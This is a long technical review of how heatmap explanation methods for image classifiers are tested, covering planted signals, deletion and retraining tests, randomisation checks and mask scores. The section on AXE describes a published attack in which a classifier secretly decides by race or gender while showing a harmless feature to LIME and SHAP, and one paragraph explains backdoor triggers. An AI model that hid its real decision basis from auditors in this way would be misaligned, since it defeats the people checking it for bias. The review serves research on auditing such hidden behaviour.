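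The results depended heavily on each method's settings. Integrated Gradients fell short of the researchers' pass mark of 0.5 with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a dark grey that most people would take for black. Black wasn't on the network's list of colours, so it set off the disturbance. LIME, which explains groups of neighbouring pixels, passed or failed depending on the software that formed the groups. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often got the sign wrong.

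The function is known exactly because its weights were set by hand, but which pixels it "uses" is less certain. The mask contains only the white pixels, even though turning a black pixel white changes the count as much as turning a white one black. Leaving out the black pixels is reasonable if black means "nothing there", but a method that measures sensitivity could fairly mark both. The effect of removing white pixels also depends on how many are removed, since removing any single one changes the remainder but removing 30 at once does not.

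### Backgrounds that give the answer away

Most researchers prefer to train their networks, so they have to check what the networks learned. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. To verify that it had learned the backgrounds, they showed it skies and bamboo forests with no animals, and 97% of the time it predicted the animal paired with that background.

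Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 15 methods with two masks, using the similarity measure SSIM. One mask was the background, and the other was the background weighted by the method's own map of the same scene without the animal. With the weighted mask, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and they concluded that the methods can reveal a reliance on the background. But that score partly compares a method with itself. An edge detector could also score well, because it would draw much the same background with or without the animal. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, had the best score with the weighted mask (0.98) and nearly the worst with the plain one (0.075).

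The 97% accuracy shows that the network can classify the images from the background alone, but not that it ignores the animals. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found high accuracy on backgrounds alone, on animals alone, and on both together. As in the case of the two sheep, either source of evidence is enough, and one of them lies outside the supposed mask, so a map that marks the dog as well as the bamboo may be right.

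The same doubt applies to later uses of the design. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) trained a network with a similar planted correlation. In one aeroplane image, Integrated Gradients marked both the plane and the sky, while a smoothed and squared version marked the sky. The paper considers the smoothed and squared version the most promising method for finding such faults. That may be true, but if the network also used the plane, the Integrated Gradients map was more faithful.

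### Scrambling the labels

Zhou and colleagues made the planted signal necessary for high accuracy. They collected photographs of similar bird species and replaced the true labels with random ones. Then they altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or darkening the centre. The birds' appearance no longer predicts the label, so a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of only 50%. More generally, if each label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, the expected accuracy without the signal is at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

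High accuracy then proves that a network relies on the known pixels. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. On a test set of 200 pictures, the probability of reaching 95% by guessing is below 10⁻⁴³.

The mask has to cover every place where the signal could appear, because a network can also use the signal's absence as evidence. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can classify a picture as negative because the top has no watermark. A faithful map would then mark the empty top. Zhou and colleagues note that Adebayo and colleagues' work and an earlier benchmark, BAM, often did not account for this possibility.

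A good method should have put nearly all its attribution inside the altered region, but none did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. It worked better for some alterations than for others, and methods often did better when a watermark was present than when it was absent. As the networks' accuracy rose during training, they depended more on the signal, but only SHAP maps of watermarks clearly showed this.

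Zhou and colleagues treat all attribution outside the region as misleading, which is too strict for some of their signals. To tell a darkened centre from a dark bird, a network can compare the centre with the edges of the picture. The edges then act as suppressors, like the background around the tetrominoes. Scrambled labels prove that a network uses the region, but it may use other pixels too. The watermark results are more reliable, since a network can recognise printed text without using pixels far from it.

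Backdoors are another way to plant a signal. A researcher stamps a small patch, called the trigger, on some of the training pictures and labels them all as one chosen class. The trained network classifies ordinary pictures normally but predicts the chosen class when the trigger is present. To check that the network relies on the trigger, the researcher stamps it on clean test pictures and counts how many predictions change. The clean and stamped versions of each picture differ only in the patch, so the patch must have caused any change in the class score. But the network may respond to only one corner of the trigger, so an explanation method that doesn't highlight the rest of the patch isn't necessarily wrong.

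### The same picture, two classifiers

The tests so far measure how much attribution falls inside a mask. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) asked whether that amount changes when the classifier does. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 pictures, made by pasting ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene in every combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, so the object should affect the first network's output far more than the second's. To verify this, they removed the objects or replaced the scenes with plain grey.

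| Test pictures | Accuracy of the object classifier | Accuracy of the scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Each network kept its accuracy without the part of the image it shouldn't need. This is better evidence that the networks use the intended pixels than the two results near 10%. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so no network could name the scene from the object alone.

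Yang and Kim compute the average attribution on the object for both classifiers and subtract:

contrast = G(object classifier) − G(scene classifier).

The worked example of the faithful and the blind method shows why this helps. If two classifiers use the object in shares p₁ and p₂ of the images, and a method puts a share a of its attribution on the pixels they use, its mass accuracies differ by

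(2a − 1)(p₁ − p₂).

A method with a = 0.9 gets a contrast of 0.8 if one classifier always uses the object and the other never does. The blind method, which scored 0.7 on any classifier, gets 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. The researcher doesn't need to know p₁ and p₂ exactly, only that p₁ is larger, because they change the size of the gaps between methods but not the order. (This assumes that each method is equally faithful to both classifiers.)

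Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the heatmap methods. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps barely changed and showed the outline of a dog even when the dog was irrelevant to the class.

Yang and Kim also varied the dog's importance more finely. They trained ten scene classifiers, adding dogs to every picture of one scene class for the first, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. A dog identifies the scene if only one class has dogs, but it is useless if all ten do. To verify the effect, they removed the dog from pictures of bamboo forests, which always had one in training. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points when six or fewer scene classes had dogs, and by at most two points when more did. This confirms that useful and useless dogs differ in importance, but doesn't confirm ten separate levels. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed the accuracy drop, while the other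 heatmaps changed much less.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a similar comparison with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in the third. They verified how much each network relied on the watermark by testing it on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUC.

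| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network clearly used the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class. The heatmaps barely reflected this. For all three kinds of network, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation across all three kinds. Whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation between the first two.

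Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. Their strongest evidence comes from reversing the brightness scale so that dark pixels have high values. Networks trained on the reversed images performed just as well, but GradientSHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less attribution than they gave the same area without it.

Some of the attribution to an uninformative watermark may have been correct, because the watermark lowered the scores of networks that had never seen one in training. The contrast between networks was also smaller than in BAM, because even the first network recognised most animals without the watermark. The study didn't include Grad-CAM, the heatmap method that did best in BAM. Both studies tested Integrated Gradients, and in both its maps changed little when the classifier's reliance on the known pixels changed.

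### From built networks to ordinary ones

A failure on a built network is easier to interpret than a success. Zhang and colleagues define a method as faithful for a class of networks if its score reaches a chosen threshold on every network in the class, so one failure disproves faithfulness, which no number of successes can prove. Yang and Kim similarly argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, but they don't claim that success will carry over to real pictures.

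Even failures need careful interpretation, as Grad-CAM's error on DiFull shows. A hand-built colour counter also differs from any trained network in ways that may affect a particular method, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their hand-built networks don't fully resemble trained ones. None of the hand-built networks is a transformer.

The best way to narrow the gap is to make the built network resemble the one that needs explaining. Zhou and colleagues recommend running such a test before explaining the real network. The developers of an X-ray classifier, for example, could first train a second network of the same design on X-rays with scrambled labels and a planted mark, then check that the heatmaps highlight the mark. This would test the explanation method on nearly the same architecture and images, though still with an artificial signal.

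The dry run's developers also know what to look for, an advantage they won't have later. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a later study involving Julius Adebayo, reports that explanation methods often reveal a spurious signal that someone already suspects, but are less effective when nobody expects one. Knowing that something is wrong may not be enough either. When Adebayo and colleagues showed people maps of a network trained on planted backgrounds, most said the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, yet some still recommended the network for sale.

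## Can a method be tested without a mask?

The developers of a hospital's X-ray classifier can test an explanation method without a human mask, even though they can't rebuild the classifier so that they know which pixels it uses. They can alter an image or the classifier's weights and record what happens to the class score or the heatmap. These tests don't penalize a faithful heatmap just because the classifier relies on the background, but they have other weaknesses.

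### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores that depend only on the classifier's output. Deletion removes pixels from highest attribution to lowest and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. A small area under this curve is good, because removing the pixels that matter should make the probability fall quickly. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

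Suppose a picture of a sheep has four equal regions, and the class probability is the sum of the visible regions' contributions. The grass on the left contributes 0.5, the grass on the right 0.3, and the sheep's head and body 0.1 each. Map A ranks the regions in that order. Map B ranks the head and body first, then the left grass, then the right grass. The table shows the class probability as regions are deleted in each map's order.

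| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (grass first) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Map B (sheep first) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.625 |

Map A correctly scores better than map B, and it also scores better on insertion, 0.675 to 0.375. Measured against a mask of the sheep, map A's rank accuracy would be 0 and map B's would be 1.

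Deletion and insertion agree here because the regions contribute independently. But in the picture of two sheep where either is enough, deleting one sheep hardly changes the classifier's score, while inserting one restores nearly all of it. A map that marks only one sheep therefore does well on insertion and poorly on deletion. Deletion also favours maps that sharply pick out a few regions, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022).

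Deletion and insertion tests also require choosing what replaces a removed pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a picture on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

RISE, the paper's own explanation method, had the best scores on both tests. On a ResNet-50, its deletion area was 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion. RISE darkens random parts of the picture and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the classifier gives the darkened picture. The deletion test works in a similar way, so RISE may have had an advantage. But occlusion also covers parts of the picture and came last, so resembling the test is not enough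 to get the best score.

### Images unlike any in training

A picture with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything the classifier was trained on, and the class score may fall for that reason alone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant value, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, and the original network failed mainly because the pictures were unlike its training data.

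Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.

Better heatmaps should make accuracy fall further. The test takes a lot of computation. With 18 explanation methods, five levels of removal, three photo datasets and five repeats, it required training 1,350 networks.

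Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

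On photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages several noisy maps, did worse than a single map. Two variants of SmoothGrad, VarGrad and one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them, did far better than random.

### What the retrained network can use

ROAR avoids unfamiliar images by testing a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. For the classifier that tells sheep from sofas by the grass, a faithful map marks the grass, so ROAR removes the grass from every picture. The new network learns to recognise the sheep instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is gone. ROAR therefore tests whether a map finds all the information about the label in the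 data, which is a fair test of faithfulness only if the original classifier used all of it.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also use the positions of the removed pixels as a cue to the label. For example, if a map outlines sheep perfectly, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a sheep-shaped hole in every picture of a sheep.

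*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way that ROAR leaks information about the class. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attribution first, so pixels with large negative attributions remain. These pixels often show a feature that the correct class shares with another class, but that is stronger evidence for the other class. Once the better evidence for the correct class is gone, the retrained network can use these pixels to recognise it.

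Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest, so a good map keeps accuracy high. They also retrain only the classification layer, using 10% of the training pictures and 10% of the usual passes through the data. This is about 100 times faster, and leaving the other layers unchanged keeps the tested network closer to the original. With ROAR, Integrated Gradients ranked best of three methods on one small dataset and worst on another. When Cai and colleagues kept the highest-ranked pixels instead, it ranked best on all three datasets.

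They treat this consistency as a sign that the new test works, because they expected Integrated Gradients to score best on theoretical grounds. But the test fills removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which probably helps it. Integrated Gradients also did well on a ResNet-50 but little better than random on Swin, a transformer. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the method, suggesting that the gradients were nearly flat along most of the path from the baseline to the image.

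### Birds with missing parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) solves the problem of unfamiliar images by including birds with missing parts among the 50,000 pictures used in the original training. The rendered birds have five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The parts come in several designs, which allow 2,592 combinations, and 50 of these, chosen at random, serve as the species. When a bird's remaining parts fit several species, the training target divides the probability equally among them.

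The researchers measure a part's importance by rendering the same scene without that part and recording how much the class score drops. They then add up the heatmap's attribution within each part and check whether these sums correlate with the drops. The test requires no retraining, so the drops come from the same network that the heatmap explains. A human-drawn mask would count all parts of the bird equally, whereas this test can show that a particular network relies on the tail and ignores the feet.

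The renderer also removes background objects one at a time. Hesse and colleagues report the share of these objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%. Without this check, a map that highlights everything could score well on a network that responds to the entire picture.

The main weakness is that the parts are redundant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing single parts assumes that the network processes each part separately. Because there are only 50 species among 2,592 possible combinations, four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. If the species are drawn at random, a bird without its tail still matches only one species about 86% of the time, and the figure is higher when any other part is removed. In those cases, a network that had learned its training targets perfectly would predict the species with the same confidence as before, although its raw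 class score might still fall. Part size can also matter, because a uniform map gives a large part more total attribution than a small one.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 test keeps the image the same and changes the network. As Hooker and colleagues summarise it, the test measures how much an explanation map changes when researchers randomise the network's weights or the training labels. Only some of the image methods examined passed the test. Arun and colleagues used the weight version on their X-ray classifiers, starting at the output layer. In the label version, researchers train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels.

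The randomisation test helps catch methods that behave like edge detectors, but *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) shows that uninformative maps easily get high scores. A random noise generator, for instance, scores highly because it draws a completely different map every time, whether or not the classifier has been randomised.

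Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map may change only a little. Randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact, so channels that had large values keep them. Suppose two channels have values of 10 and 0.1, and the next layer multiplies each by a random weight from the same normal distribution. The first channel contributes more than the second 99.4% of the time. A faithful map of the randomised network should therefore highlight much the same places.

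Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it seems, at least when only the later layers are random. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test is inadequate for ranking methods, and they found that its rankings differ from those of tests that measure the effect on the output.

### Predicting the classifier's answer from its neighbours

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXE, which scores explanations without altered inputs or reference explanations. AXE is based on the idea that a good explanation should help people predict what the classifier will do. For each case, it takes only the n features that the explanation ranks highest. It finds the k cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features, and uses the classifier's answers for these neighbours to predict its answer for the original case.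 The score is the share of correct predictions.

In the worked example, the data form four clusters around the points (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The classifier outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive. For a case at (2, 2), an explanation based on the first feature leads to neighbours from the two clusters on the right, where the output is always 1, so the score is about 1. An explanation based on the second feature leads to neighbours from the two upper clusters. The classifier outputs 0 for half of them, so the score is about 0.5.

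The main experiment used an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. The attacked classifier decides by race or gender on realistic cases but behaves differently on the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP generates to compute an explanation, so a harmless feature appears most important. Rawal and colleagues built explanations that named either the protected feature or a harmless decoy, then checked which kind scored better. They did this for ten combinations of dataset, attack and number of decoys.

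AXE scored the true explanation higher in all ten. A test that changes the most important features failed in three of the ten, and one that changes the least important features failed in seven. Those two tests also rely on artificial cases, so an attack designed to fool LIME or SHAP can fool them too. On German credit data with the attack on LIME, AXE gave the true explanation 1.00 and the decoy 0.68, while the test that changes the most important features gave the true explanation 0.03 and the decoy 0.15.

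All this evidence comes from tabular data about people, not images. The attack experiment uses credit and criminal justice data, and a wider comparison adds income data. AXE would be difficult to apply to photographs because the same pixel may show an ear in one picture and the sky in another, while a column such as "age" means the same thing for every person.

AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the classifier's answer, not whether the classifier uses it. If a classifier responds only to grass and every sheep stands on grass, the sheep predicts its answer perfectly, so AXE could give the top score to an explanation that highlights the sheep. AXE has trouble with suppressors too. In the example, the classifier subtracts a noise input x₂ from x₁ and so weights both equally, but x₂ alone predicts its answer only half the time.

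*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) repeats the ten tests and applies the argument to choosing between classifiers. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may work in different ways. Explanations could show which of them relies on a protected feature. Scoring explanations against a fixed reference, such as a human mask, hinders this because the same explanation scores best for every model in the set.

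### Testing the tests

Tomsett and colleagues had already questioned the reliability of such measures in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020). Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues cite that work in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) as concluding that the measures are too fragile to rank explanation methods reliably.

One way to check a measure is to give it maps that explain nothing. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared three such dummies (random noise, an edge detector and a blob in the centre) with nine real methods on 14 measures, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. No faithfulness measure consistently ranked all three dummies badly. Deletion ranked random noise well on a ResNet-50, and one measure ranked the blob first on one dataset and last on the other.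 Random noise also did well on weight randomisation, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts.

The ranking of explanation methods depended heavily on the colour that replaced the removed pixels. Stassin and colleagues compared the rankings from black, white, random and uniform fills using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when half of all pairs of methods are in the same order. For deletion, τ was sometimes below 0.2, meaning that two fills ordered fewer than 60% of pairs the same way. A version of deletion that removes whole patches gave much more stable rankings, with τ above 0.85.

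Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tried the opposite check, comparing measures with attributions they believed to be correct. They placed six kinds of geometric shape on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same backgrounds for every class. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers then used ten explanation methods to test which measures gave high scores to maps that matched the shapes.

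Average Drop, a popular measure, did worst. It multiplies the picture by the heatmap and records how much the classifier's confidence falls, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. ROAD did better. It fills removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings, which makes the pictures less strange without retraining the classifier. Its score is the class probability after removing the lowest-ranked pixels minus the probability after removing the highest-ranked ones, averaged over several amounts of removal.

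Domeniconi and colleagues combine ROAD with two other quantities in a new measure, ARCC:

ARCC = 3 ÷ (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD).

Complexity is the share of the picture that the map highlights. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, which is computed after multiplying the picture by the first map. ARCC is a harmonic mean, which is low if any part is low. For example, a map with a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.5 and a ROAD score of 0.02 would have an ordinary average of 0.47 but an ARCC of 0.06.

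ARCC had the highest correlation with the reference attributions on the shapes, and did about as well as ROAD on FunnyBirds. Its advantage on the shapes may come partly from its complexity term, which favours small maps, since many of the shapes are small. That term would also penalise a faithful map of a classifier that uses evidence from all over the picture. The reference attributions are uncertain, for the same reasons as the tetromino masks in *XAI-TRIS*.

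*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent "blurriness bias", so part of a method's score may reflect how smooth its maps are.

### Heatmaps for an AI-image detector

Kuturin and colleagues (July 2026) scored the same maps with a deletion test and with masks. Their classifier detects AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews, where a fake picture of a damaged product could win a refund. A customer whose claim is rejected may appeal, so the researchers asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence.

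They blurred regions in the order given by the heatmap and recorded the average fall in the detector's raw score. A map passed only if it lowered the score reliably more than a random map did. The 17 maps tested included two controls that ignore the detector (a blob in the centre and an edge detector). On 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region, 12 maps passed. On 60 fully generated pictures, eight passed. Neither control passed on either set.

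The result depended heavily on the detector. An earlier version of the detector had called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map beat the random one when tested on that version. When a detector gives nearly the same answer whatever happens to the picture, deleting the right region has little effect. Deletion tests therefore also measure the classifier to some extent, although they don't penalise it for using the background.

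For the edited photographs, the mask is the region the tool was instructed to change. The table compares the deletion test with three mask scores for some of the maps. Pixel AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, as in the chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues.

| Map | Deletion: advantage over random | Pixel AP | Mass accuracy | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 |
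| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.420 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.197 | 0.226 | 0.300 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.170 |
| Raw attention | 0.065 | 0.387 | 0.280 | 0.475 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.205 |
| Centre blob | 0.037 (not significant) | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 |
| Edge detector | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 |

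Attention rollout and raw attention use the weights a transformer applies when it combines patches. Region ensemble, the researchers' own method, blurs or scores connected regions instead of square patches.

Kuturin and colleagues say that the deletion ranking follows none of the mask rankings. The exact orders do differ, but across 14 explanation methods the rank correlation between the deletion test and the mask scores is 0.65 to 0.75, calculated from the published averages. This excludes RISE, which had usable maps for the mask scores on only five photographs. Adding the centre blob and the edge detector lowers the correlation to about 0.4 for pixel AP and the pointing game. On this detector, the mask scores ranked real explanation methods roughly as the deletion test did, but ranked maps that don't depend on the classifier much too high.

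This agreement may not carry over to other classifiers. The edited region is the fake part of the photograph, so a working detector is likely to use it, whereas an X-ray classifier could rely on an easier shortcut elsewhere in the image. The masks were also imprecise. For one editing tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the region it was instructed to change.

The choice of fill could also change the deletion ranking. On the earlier detector, replacing the blur with an average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for region methods as a group, and the researchers didn't repeat this check on the final detector. The rankings differ more in other studies. In *AttributionLab*, scoring methods against known pixels gave a different ranking from insertion and deletion. In Arun and colleagues' study, XRAI had the best mask scores but failed the weight randomisation test.

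## What is comparison with a human mask still good for?

A mask score is a poor test of whether an explanation method is faithful, but people also compare heatmaps with masks for other reasons. An engineer may want to check whether a classifier relies on the object, a researcher may want to find objects without paying people to outline them, and a hospital may want heatmaps that help its staff.

### Auditing a classifier

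In the worked example of the faithful and the blind method, one score s couldn't determine both a, the share of attribution on the pixels the classifier uses, and p, the share of images in which it uses the object. If other tests have already established a, the formula can be solved for p:

p = (s − 1 + a) ÷ (2a − 1).

A score of 0.58 with a = 0.9 gives p = 0.6. A rough estimate of a is often enough. If a is between 0.8 and 0.95, the same score puts p between 0.59 and 0.63, and a score of 0.3 puts it between 0.17 and 0.28. Used this way, the score describes the classifier, which is how Bang and colleagues read it when they compared ImageNet classifiers.

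An audit of this kind worked in plant science, although the experts judged the maps by eye instead of computing a score. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from infected ones. One network reached 99% accuracy on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. This was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps highlighted the agar, the gel the pieces of leaf lay on.

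The researchers then retrained the network with a penalty on gradients in the regions an expert considered irrelevant. They tested both versions without heatmaps by replacing the background of the test images with a uniform one.

| Background in the test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the background regions | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the full images | 50% | 82% |

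The first network evidently depended on the background, as Grad-CAM had suggested, but not exclusively. It still got 81% right with a uniform average background, which carries no information about the disease, so it must have learned something from the leaves. Its fall to 50%, no better than chance, was probably due in large part to a background unlike any it had seen in training.

Schramowski and colleagues also found a network that recognised horses in PASCAL VOC photographs by a source tag in the corner. After they corrected the network, its heatmaps no longer marked the tag, and its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. This is weaker evidence that the network stopped using the tag, because the training had penalised attribution to that region. Covering the tag and measuring the change in the horse score would be a better check.

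### When the score becomes the training target

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Using Explanations to Guide Models*, made the mask score itself part of the training objective:

loss = classification loss − λ · (share of positive attribution inside the box).

The term in brackets is mass accuracy, and λ sets its weight. The paper calls this the Energy loss and compares it with several alternatives, including an L1 loss, which pulls the map towards a completely filled box.

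The Energy loss needs few annotations. With boxes on 25 training images, 1% of the PASCAL VOC training data, mass accuracy rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score for classification fell by 0.3 points. Making the boxes up to 50% larger hardly affected the result. These figures come from B-cos networks, which have a built-in map of each pixel's contribution. For maps of the input pixels, ordinary networks gained less mass accuracy and lost more classification accuracy.

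The Energy loss gave the best mass accuracy, and the L1 loss gave the best IoU. Each loss did best on the score it most resembles, so a reader who saw only one score would mostly learn which loss the researchers had used. A high score after such training is not independent evidence that the network relies on the object, because the training may have changed mainly the heatmap, as experiments by Heo and colleagues and by Bassi and colleagues suggest.

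Rao and colleagues did have independent evidence from Waterbirds-100, a dataset where every training image shows waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. When the researchers used boxes for 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds shown on land, the hardest group, rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss. Neither loss directly rewards accuracy on that group, so the gain suggests that the networks relied more on the birds. But 56.1% is not much better than guessing between two classes, so the background must still have had a strong influence.

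On ordinary photographs, improving the networks' localisation usually reduced their accuracy somewhat. Rao and colleagues explain that context remains useful when the test photographs resemble the training ones. If training discourages a network from using riders to help recognise bicycles, the network loses a helpful clue.

Correcting the training data instead of the heatmap keeps the mask score available as a check, because training on the corrected data doesn't reward any particular heatmap. Schramowski and colleagues tried this on small pictures of clothing with planted decoy pixels. They added copies of each training picture with the decoy pixels set to random values, so the decoy no longer predicted the label. Test accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one copy per picture and to 85% with three, which matched the result of penalizing gradients.

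### Finding objects from image labels

In weakly supervised localisation, the human mask is the correct target because the map's purpose is to find the object. If the label is "duck", the map should cover the whole duck and nothing else, even if the classifier relied on only the head or on the surrounding water.

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues prove that image labels alone may not be enough to locate an object. Suppose 95% of pictures containing a duck's head are labelled "duck", along with 60% of those containing water and 40% of those containing webbed feet, which other birds also have. If a map scores each patch by these probabilities, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Thresholding can recover the duck only if every part of it is at least as strongly associated with the label as every part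 of the background. Adding pictures of water without ducks would help, as would more pictures of ducks with visible feet.

Researchers had avoided this problem by tuning their methods using human boxes or masks, sometimes those of the test set. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of annotated images for tuning, tried 30 random settings for each method, and scored the maps in ways that don't depend on a fixed threshold. The table gives averages over three architectures. It shows the percentage of images where the predicted box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with a human one for ImageNet and CUB (bird photographs), and the area under the precision-recall curve for pixels for OpenImages.

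| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of six methods, chosen for each dataset | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained on the tuning set's annotations | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, is the oldest of the six methods. Published results had suggested large improvements since CAM, for example from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, using a score that also requires the predicted class to be correct. With equal tuning, the best later method beat CAM by an average of 0.2 points across the three datasets.

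In the last row, a simple network trained on the five or ten annotated images per class beat all the methods that had used those images only for tuning. A few masks are probably better used for training a network than for choosing settings for a heatmap.

Even equal tuning may overstate the accuracy possible without human boxes. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) reports that tuning on hand-drawn boxes can overestimate localisation accuracy, and proposes choosing the threshold with automatically generated boxes instead. Existing programs that suggest likely object regions produce these boxes, so nobody has to draw them for the validation images.

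### Heatmaps as a starting point for segmentation

Some researchers also use heatmaps in place of human-drawn masks to train a segmentation network. Somani and Prasad object in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* that a heatmap can be faithful and still be a bad substitute. If a classifier recognises a bird by its belly, a faithful map leaves out the rest of the bird. If it recognises boats by water, the segmentation network may learn to label water as "boat".

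They measured how incomplete the maps were by comparing them with masks from SAM2, a large pretrained segmentation network. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM covered only 50% to 60% of the object on average, and at least 30% of the area that LIME and SHAP highlighted often lay outside the object. The paper also reports an average IoU of 0.70 for Grad-CAM on this dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the coverage figure because IoU can never exceed coverage. The two figures may come from different thresholds or reference masks.

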